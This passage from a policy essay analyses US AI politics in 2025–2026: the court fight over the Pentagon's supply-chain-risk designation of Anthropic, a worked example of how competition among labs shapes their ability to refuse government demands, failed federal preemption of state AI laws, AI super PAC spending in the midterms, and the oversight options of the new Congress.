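The rulings are hard to reconcile here because they find different motives in the same dispute. Katsas explains convincingly why the Pentagon stopped wanting Claude. He doesn't explain why Hegseth told unrelated firms to shun Anthropic, but he didn't have to, because only Lin was reviewing that order. The government's lawyers could argue that the broad measures and the narrow one had different causes. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that they told the appeals court the two designations were separate actions. But Hegseth made both designations on the same day, four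 days after calling Anthropic arrogant, so it is difficult to believe that he signed one as punishment and the other purely for contractual reasons.

Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented. She relied on the standard rule that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the words before it. She argued that "otherwise manipulate", coming after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, and that Congress had been thinking of foreign saboteurs, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree "to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

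Katsas can fairly reply that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 after writing "an adversary" in the earlier law, and judges usually assume that such changes are deliberate. But his reading gives officials very wide discretion. The lawyers writing in National Law Review pointed out that a software company might count as a risk if it can cut off a customer for not paying, or if it sends out updates. All the frontier labs train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with biological weapons. If motive is irrelevant, the Pentagon could probably use the same argument against any of them.

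### What remains in force

As of late November 2026, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Lin's ruling had set aside the wider measures, so civilian agencies could use Claude, and contractors could use it in their other work.

That line is less clear in practice than on paper. The ban applies to individual companies through contract clauses that cover products used in performing the contract. Nobody has settled whether this includes a payroll program with Claude inside it, and National Law Review expects some contractors to drop Anthropic's products altogether to be safe. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observed that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to create these risks.

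On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The administration opposed the request on November 18, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By late November the court had announced no decision and the parties no settlement. Reporters had also expected the government to appeal Lin's August ruling (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

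In California, the court moved faster than the safety argument would suggest, and Lin stopped the broadest measures within weeks. The D.C. Circuit took longer, ruling 200 days after Anthropic sued. By then, the Pentagon's 180-day period for removing Claude had been over for more than three weeks. If Anthropic had won, it would have regained the right to compete for work that its rivals had already had months to take over.

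### One, two and four suppliers

Hegseth could do without Claude because other labs sold similar models. Davidson and colleagues recommend having several suppliers, but a simple example with invented numbers shows that this makes it harder for a lab to refuse.

Suppose officials offer $200 million for AI without limits on its use. A lab that agrees loses $60 million because customers and staff leave. If every lab refuses, the officials accept the limits and divide the work equally among the labs. If any lab agrees, only those that agree share the money.

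A sole supplier refuses. It earns $200 million with its limits in place and only $140 million without them.

If two equally good labs both refuse, each earns $100 million. But if only one refuses, the other gets the whole contract and nets $140 million. The lab that refused earns nothing, when it could have earned $40 million ($100 million minus $60 million) by agreeing too. Both labs therefore agree and earn $40 million each, although both would have earned more if they had both refused.

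With four labs, each gains only $50 million if all refuse, while a lab that agrees alone still gains $140 million. Three labs agree and net about $7 million each. The fourth refuses because a quarter of the contract would not cover its costs.

In general, all the labs will hold out only if agreeing costs each of them at least

P(1 − 1/n)

where P is the value of the contract and n is the number of labs. For a $200 million contract that is nothing with one lab, $100 million with two and $150 million with four. More competition makes refusal harder to sustain.

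But competition makes it harder for officials to get exclusive access to a powerful model, because every lab with an equally good model would have to withhold it from everyone else. Each lab has a strong reason to refuse, since it could sell to all the customers its rivals had turned away. The table assumes that each lab has a 30% chance of giving officials what they want and decides independently of the others.

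| Equally capable labs | Chance that at least one drops its limits | Chance that all grant exclusive access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 9% |
| 4 | 76% | Under 1% |

Officials who want a lab to drop its limits need only one willing supplier, so the first figure in the four-lab row is the chance that at least one lab agrees, 1 − 0.7⁴. Exclusive access requires all four labs to agree, so the second figure is 0.3⁴.

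The argument that competition acts as a check rests on a weak assumption, that the labs decide independently. They watch each other, and a second lab may agree more quickly after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The government can also press several labs at once, as it did when it restricted new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026. Rivalry offers much less protection against exclusive access when officials can impose it on the whole industry than when they must bargain with each lab separately.

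### What protected Anthropic

Events in 2026 partly followed the example. Hegseth told Amodei in person that he had other vendors, OpenAI signed within hours, and by May the Pentagon had agreements with seven companies. Hegseth's January order called for new AI contracts to include the clause that Anthropic had refused. Yet Anthropic did not give in, and it did far better than a company that had lost the government's trust might expect.

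Anthropic had supporters in court, including employees of its rivals. Thirty-eight people who worked at major AI companies told Lin that the punishment would discourage professional debate about the risks of AI. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Trade associations, retired military officers and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy for Trump, backed the company there too.

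The employees signed in a personal capacity, so they did not commit their employers. They matter because they could raise the cost of agreeing. Skilled AI researchers are scarce, and if enough of them would quit over a contract, that cost could rise from the example's $60 million to more than $150 million, and no lab would agree while the others refused. In February the cost was evidently too low to stop OpenAI from signing, though the criticism may have helped get the ban on domestic surveillance added a few days later.

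Anthropic's private business also kept growing. On November 19 it listed its shares on the Nasdaq in an offering that raised $81.3 billion, which Adevărul describes as the largest ever. Katsas had already cited Anthropic's soaring valuation in doubting that the designation had hurt its reputation. Lin gave the growth little weight because it came after she had blocked the broader measures.

Both judges have a point. The designation that Katsas upheld was in force the whole time, so a leading lab can evidently survive losing the Pentagon's business and its contractors' military work. Nobody knows whether it could survive a boycott by every company that sells to the military. In the month before Lin intervened, more than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about dealing with it, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug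 Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A smaller lab, or one whose customers were mostly contractors, might have gone out of business before the first hearing.

Going public may make the next refusal harder. The day after the listing, Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. Its shares had closed at $97.17 and were trading near $87 the next morning, according to Freedom Bunker. They may have been falling anyway, as newly listed shares often do. But executives considering a quarrel with the government must now think about shareholders who can sell within minutes of an official's remark.

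Officials continued to seek Anthropic's models. White House staff discussed cooperation on Mythos with Amodei in April, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. CNBC reported that the military used Claude in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed, although Trump's phase-out period allowed some continued use. In May, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". The administration also disagreed internally about the ban. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that Michael publicly reaffirmed the ban in September, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had made comments that seemed to contradict it.

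Lin took this interest as a sign that officials never really believed Anthropic was a saboteur. It also shows the value of a technical lead. The example assumed that the labs were equally good, but in April 2026 no other lab offered a model with Mythos's hacking abilities, so Anthropic was nearly the sole supplier for that purpose. The lead lasted less than three months, until OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready.

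A lab with a large lead over its rivals can refuse government demands more safely, but it is also the supplier from which a small group could most easily get exclusive access. Market competition is therefore unlikely to protect against both exclusive access and pressure on labs to accept government demands. A law that set the same limits on government use for every lab would do better, because no lab could then win a contract by dropping them.

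## Congress, the states and changing coalitions as checks

Congress has not passed a law that sets common limits for the labs. In 2025 its main fight over AI was whether to stop the states from setting their own. OpenAI, Google and several other large companies wanted relief from state AI laws, and so did a White House whose party controlled both chambers. Such relief should have been the easiest thing for their alliance to get through Congress.

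### Two defeats in Congress

In May 2025 the House approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill, which passed by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who was then a close ally of Trump, said afterward that she hadn't known about the ban and would have voted no if she had. Senate rules keep most non-budget matters out of such bills, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican in charge of the provision, changed it to require states that wanted a share of new federal broadband money to stop enforcing their AI laws.

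The companies mostly argued that complying with different state laws would cost too much. *Don't Trust Trump?* (Claypool, 2026) quotes Altman telling Cruz at a hearing that he could hardly imagine how OpenAI would "comply with 50 different sets of regulation". Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium on state AI laws with Cruz, then abandoned it because she thought it could still block laws that protected children and musicians.

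On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, since Cruz voted to remove his own provision after the deal with Blackburn collapsed. Still, the vote shows that the companies and the White House could not keep even Trump's party united on the question.

In November, Trump called for a single federal standard, and Republicans again offered colleagues language to block state AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). House leaders considered attaching the language to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. They dropped the idea in early December, when Democrats and a good number of Republicans objected.

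### What the president could do alone

On December 11, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. The order also denied states with "onerous" AI laws any money left in a federal broadband program after the networks were paid for. The president had revived on his own the kind of funding condition that the Senate had rejected five months earlier.

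The order has a legal weakness, since a president's instruction to his own agencies cannot override a state law. To get one struck down, the administration must persuade a court that the Constitution or an existing statute forbids it. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has consistently made this objection.

A year later, the administration was still waiting for such a ruling. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes where the administration's efforts stood on November 29, 2026.

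- The Justice Department and Musk's xAI had both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law. Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before any court ruled. The new version relies on notices to consumers, and EPIC complained that it dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".
- In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement. It would treat laws like Colorado's as overridden wherever they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

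Colorado is the order's clearest success, though the order was not the only cause. Governor Jared Polis had wanted changes to the 2024 law since he signed it.

In October, Attorney General Todd Blanche merged the task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its staff and open cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The new task force deals mainly with foreign governments, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI. It also coordinates the Justice Department's own civil suits, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, so the campaign against state laws could continue, though it is now only one of the task force's jobs.

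### The states kept legislating

Governor Newsom had signed a California law on frontier models, SB 53, in September 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047. The largest developers must publish their plans for preventing catastrophic harm and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they may not punish employees who warn of dangers. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the similar RAISE Act within two weeks of Trump's order. The act requires incident reports within 72 hours and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois had banned the use of AI to provide therapy in August 2025, a month after the Senate vote.

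Companies did better at softening these laws than at stopping them. Hochul cut the maximum fine in the New York bill from $30 million to $3 million after the industry objected. In Connecticut, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, asked for a veto of a broad AI bill but didn't get one. By CCIA's count, states enacted 131 AI laws in 2025 out of 1,134 proposed.

Meanwhile the federal proposals shrank. The 2025 ban would have blocked most state AI laws for ten years. In June 2026 a House draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it. In July the two members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would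 limit states in only three areas. It would stop them from adding duties for developers on transparency about risk, outside audits and incident reporting.

After the midterms, Trahan proposed turning even that into "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones standing. The companies had wanted a ceiling that no state could exceed. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not accepted the change, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him.

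The case for one national rule is stronger than these defeats suggest. At a December debate, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave the example of states that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Such conflicts hurt small firms most. But in 2025 Congress proposed to block state laws while offering almost nothing in their place, and many senators who might have accepted a national standard would not block those laws without one.

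### Divisions on the right and among the labs

The alliance failed in Congress largely because neither side was united. Investors close to Trump, such as David Sacks and Marc Andreessen, wanted light national rules and argued that state laws would slow the United States in its race with China. Populists such as Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley distrusted the companies, worried about children and jobs, and saw preempting state laws as a favor to Silicon Valley.

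The White House stopped an AI bill in Utah, but Republican voters still backed the bill's sponsor. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, wrote a bill that would have made large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a committee without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the senate. In June, Fiefia challenged a sitting Republican senator and won the primary with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He plans to bring the bill back in 2027.

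Anthropic broke with OpenAI and Google over the 2025 moratorium and endorsed SB 53. By 2026, people connected with the labs were funding rival super PACs. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its main donors include Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic.

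This split makes it harder for the industry as a whole to strike a bargain with officials, since each camp has the money and the motive to expose favors the other receives. But neither camp is independent of the industry, since both promote AI and are funded largely by technology money.

### The money in the 2026 elections

The table combines figures from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (NDTV Profit) and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, Politico). The rows overlap because the Brockmans, Andreessen and Horowitz helped fund Leading the Future.

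| Donor or group | Amount | What it backed | How it fared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | Candidates of both parties, many in safe seats | 41 of 48 elected, but it lost its biggest competitive race |
| Public First | More than $63 million | Candidates of both parties who favor stricter rules | 10 of 17 elected |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $50 million | Mostly Republican causes, and Leading the Future | Greg Brockman withdrew a further $25 million |
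| Andreessen and Horowitz | $116 million | Mainly Republicans, and Leading the Future | Republicans lost both chambers |
| Elon Musk | More than $445 million | Republicans, about half of it in Texas | Democrats won nearly every statewide race in Texas |

Musk's total may be higher. *Big Tech CEOs Could Soon Be Forced to Testify Under Oath* cites a CNBC figure of at least $474 million. Either way, he spent nearly four times as much as the two AI groups combined, and his money went to Republicans generally and was not tied to any particular AI policy.

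Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races and Public First's won 59%, but these rates mean little because a group can raise its rate by backing people who would win anyway. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Two committees linked to it spent $4.8 million trying to save Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points. She lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline" during the race.

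A super PAC can also influence legislators it never advertises against by making them fear that it will, and this seems to have been part of Leading the Future's plan. In the June primary for a House seat in Manhattan, it spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a coauthor of New York's RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, but he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district did not get a representative who opposed regulation.

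The victory also hurt the group in other ways. It stirred up AI safety supporters around the country, and OpenAI's employees protested so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. By then, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), AI super PACs were changing tactics under pressure from voters of both parties.

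Donations did not reliably buy agreement, either. In Florida, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor. He publicly supported state AI regulation that the group's funders opposed, and went on to win.

This evidence fits the research on money in Congress better than it fits fears that the industry buys elections. But a single cycle with a strong national swing is poor evidence of what the money would do in a close year. The evidence also doesn't cover the gifts to Trump personally or to his causes.

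### November 3

According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44. They also took six governorships from Republicans, for a total of 30, and gained attorney general offices in five states, including Texas and Ohio.

AI contributed to the 2026 midterm results. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that opposition to data centers helped shape several key races. But the president's party usually loses seats in a midterm, and voters were also angry about corruption, so nobody can say how many seats changed hands because of AI.

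The new House will include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. Public First supported both candidates, so money connected to one lab helped elect people whose laws other labs had tried to override.

The local results may affect the labs sooner. Stan reports that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Trump's permitting order does not cover local zoning, so these votes are a check that no federal official can waive. But if towns refuse private sites, federal land becomes more valuable, which could leave the labs more dependent on the administration.

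### What the incoming chairs plan to investigate

Robert Garcia of California, who is set to lead the House Oversight Committee, posted "Lawyer up" on election night. On November 18 he sent letters telling people to keep their records. House Oversight Democrats' *Incoming Oversight Chairman Robert Garcia Launches Document Preservation Letters* (2026) lists four subjects: "Corporate Corruption", the Trump family, misconduct at the Department of Homeland Security, and the government's handling of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

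One of the 13 letters went to Catherine Townsend, who heads the Trust for the National Mall, according to Texas Public Radio's *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records* (2026). The trust collects private donations for the White House ballroom, including the $22 million from Google's settlement with Trump. Her records may be the most useful of those Garcia has asked people to keep for judging whether Google, which owns a frontier lab, got anything in return for its money.

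Other plans are less definite. The first corporate targets could be Apple, Meta and Musk's companies, according to a Washington Post report cited in The New Republic's *Democrats Put Tech Giants That Courted Trump at the Top*. House Democrats want to know how the administration used Grok, xAI's chatbot, in the capture of Nicolás Maduro. They also want to ask Meta about the secrecy agreements it demanded from local governments near its data centers. But Klawans (2026) noted on November 19, in *Who will Democrats investigate in the new Congress?*, that the party had not made a final choice of targets.

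Nvidia is the exception, because both parties were already investigating it. Lau and colleagues summarize a scandal that began when The New York Times reported on Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company accused of helping to get restricted chips to China. According to the Times, US intelligence officials believed that a former Megaspeed executive with a close relationship to Jensen Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12. The board said on November 17 that it did not intend to bring him back, but it did so six days later, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors.

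By May, the Commerce Department had also approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Its agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed for smuggling, and the case went to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers got in touch. The department says it followed proper procedure, and a transfer to prosecutors can be a sign that a case is serious.

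Of the events of these two years, this one looks most like a company and officials protecting each other. Nvidia got licenses worth billions of dollars, and its chief executive got his job back with the president's help. It is not known what, if anything, Trump got in return. In the statements collected in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026), legislators mostly demand to know this. Garcia objected to a president getting involved in the board decisions of a company he has invested in. Republicans also broke with Trump. Senator John Curtis of Utah asked who in the government had spoken to the board and what they had said.

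Republicans did much of this work themselves. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licensing records, and three House committees arranged to question Huang on December 1. The Commerce Department tightened a rule on remote access to chips on November 16 and blacklisted Megaspeed a week later. Where national security was at stake, Congress acted without a change of party control, though it relied on newspapers to learn what had happened.

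### What the new Congress can do

The new Congress sits from January 3, 2027. Its powers fall into two groups, depending on whether Trump has to agree.

New laws need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Even before a veto, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. The 60-vote rule favors whichever side wants Congress to do nothing. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed to it soon after the election, but it had worked against his side a year earlier, when a stand-alone preemption bill could not have reached 60 votes.

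Congress has sometimes beaten Trump by putting its demands into a must-pass bill. In January 2021 it overrode his veto of that year's defense bill with large majorities from both parties. In November 2026 Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat due to succeed him, both supported adding chip export limits to the new defense bill. That bill may therefore restrict the labs' most important supplier, even though supporters of relief for the labs could not get it into the 2025 bill.

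Trump cannot veto a subpoena, a hearing or a refusal to confirm his nominees. A committee can order a company to hand over its emails with the White House and order its executives to testify under oath. These orders are hard to enforce. If a witness refuses, the House can vote to hold him in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. The House can also sue, but that is slow. It subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not hear his testimony until June 2021. A similar delay starting in January 2027 would outlast Trump's term.

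The administration has already signaled that it will resist Democrats' plans. On November 9 its counsel, Will Scharf, wrote to Garcia that the plans "may cross the line into blatant criminality", a claim that legal experts widely rejected.

Investigators may therefore go to the companies. The National Law Review's *Preparing for Congressional Oversight in the 120th Congress* warns businesses that refusing to cooperate is riskier for them than for the administration. A public company has to consider its shareholders, lawsuits, its reputation and the next Justice Department. Most federal crimes can be prosecuted within five years, so an offense committed in late 2025 could still be prosecuted in 2030, after Trump leaves office, unless he pardons it.

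That route has worked before, but slowly. In 2019 a House committee subpoenaed Trump's financial records from his accounting firm, Mazars. The firm did not resist, but Trump sued to block the subpoena, and the committee started getting documents only in September 2022. He would have a weaker claim over a lab's own contracts and emails than over his personal finances. He could still claim that discussions with his staff were confidential, and even a lawsuit he eventually loses can take two years.

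States avoid some of these obstacles. On November 15, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, claiming that it had misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, as his office announced in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Trump can't dismiss Bonta or pardon state offenses. But states have no access to classified contracts, so they can police what a lab does to the public much more easily than what it does for the Pentagon.

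### Whether these checks are enough

The strongest evidence that Congress, the states and changing coalitions act as checks is the record of attempts to preempt state AI laws. The White House and most of the labs wanted preemption for two years, with friendly majorities in Congress, but could not get it through the Senate. They got an executive order, the weakening of one law in Colorado and the failure of one bill in Utah. Then their party lost both chambers, and some of the people they had tried to stop won seats in Congress. If they were conspiring against the public, this record suggests that the conspiracy was not very powerful.

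But preemption was hard for the alliance because it needed votes in Congress. The chip licenses, the choice of federal sites, the stake in Intel, the release controls of June 2026 and the list of trusted partners all went ahead without one, as none was required. Trump's opponents can issue a subpoena nearly two years after his inauguration at the earliest. By then companies will have built on the sites and agencies will have grown used to the software. A hearing in 2027 could expose a bad deal made in 2025 but couldn't easily undo it. That delay is tolerable for ordinary favoritism, but would be much less so for the kind of coup that Davidson and colleagues describe.

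The checks may work in advance, because executives know that a hostile Congress could one day read their emails. Sharma's *Companies that courted Donald Trump brace for congressional investigations* offers some evidence for this. It reports that, according to lawyers and congressional staff, likely targets have opened back channels to Democrats and most will cooperate to some degree. Companies would be expected to do roughly this if they doubted that their arrangement with current officials would last. But companies still paid for the ballroom in 2025, when a Democratic House was already a visible prospect.

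The industry began adjusting before the election. In April 2026 OpenAI published a policy paper calling for a public wealth fund, a stronger safety net and continued work on safeguards, including state regulation. A year earlier the company had asked the White House for relief from state laws. Claypool, a critic of the industry, reads the paper as preparation for a Democratic Congress. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026), published in Semafor three days after the White House accord of September 29, reported that industry leaders were bracing for Democratic control despite their warm reception. Conway has started a separate effort to repair Silicon Valley's relations with Democrats, and Nvidia has looked for Democratic lobbyists.

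This is what the accommodation view predicts, but it also raises a doubt about the new majority. Legum (2026) points out in *Will the new Congress stand up to Big Tech?* that Democratic leaders also receive funding from large technology companies and have ties to them. Democrats also disagree about what they want. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, campaigned for a federal moratorium on new data centers, while Jimmy Panetta of California, whom Leading the Future supported, stresses "preserving American innovation and competitiveness". Semafor reported that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their committees.

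A new majority in Congress would also leave the labs just as dependent on the executive. In January 2027 they would still need licenses, sites and release decisions from the same officials, while a second group of politicians demanded their attention. Some Democrats want to give the government power to intervene when a model fails safety tests. But Trump's appointees would hold that power until January 2029, so a Congress that wanted to restrain both the labs and the president would have to limit officials' discretion in the same law.
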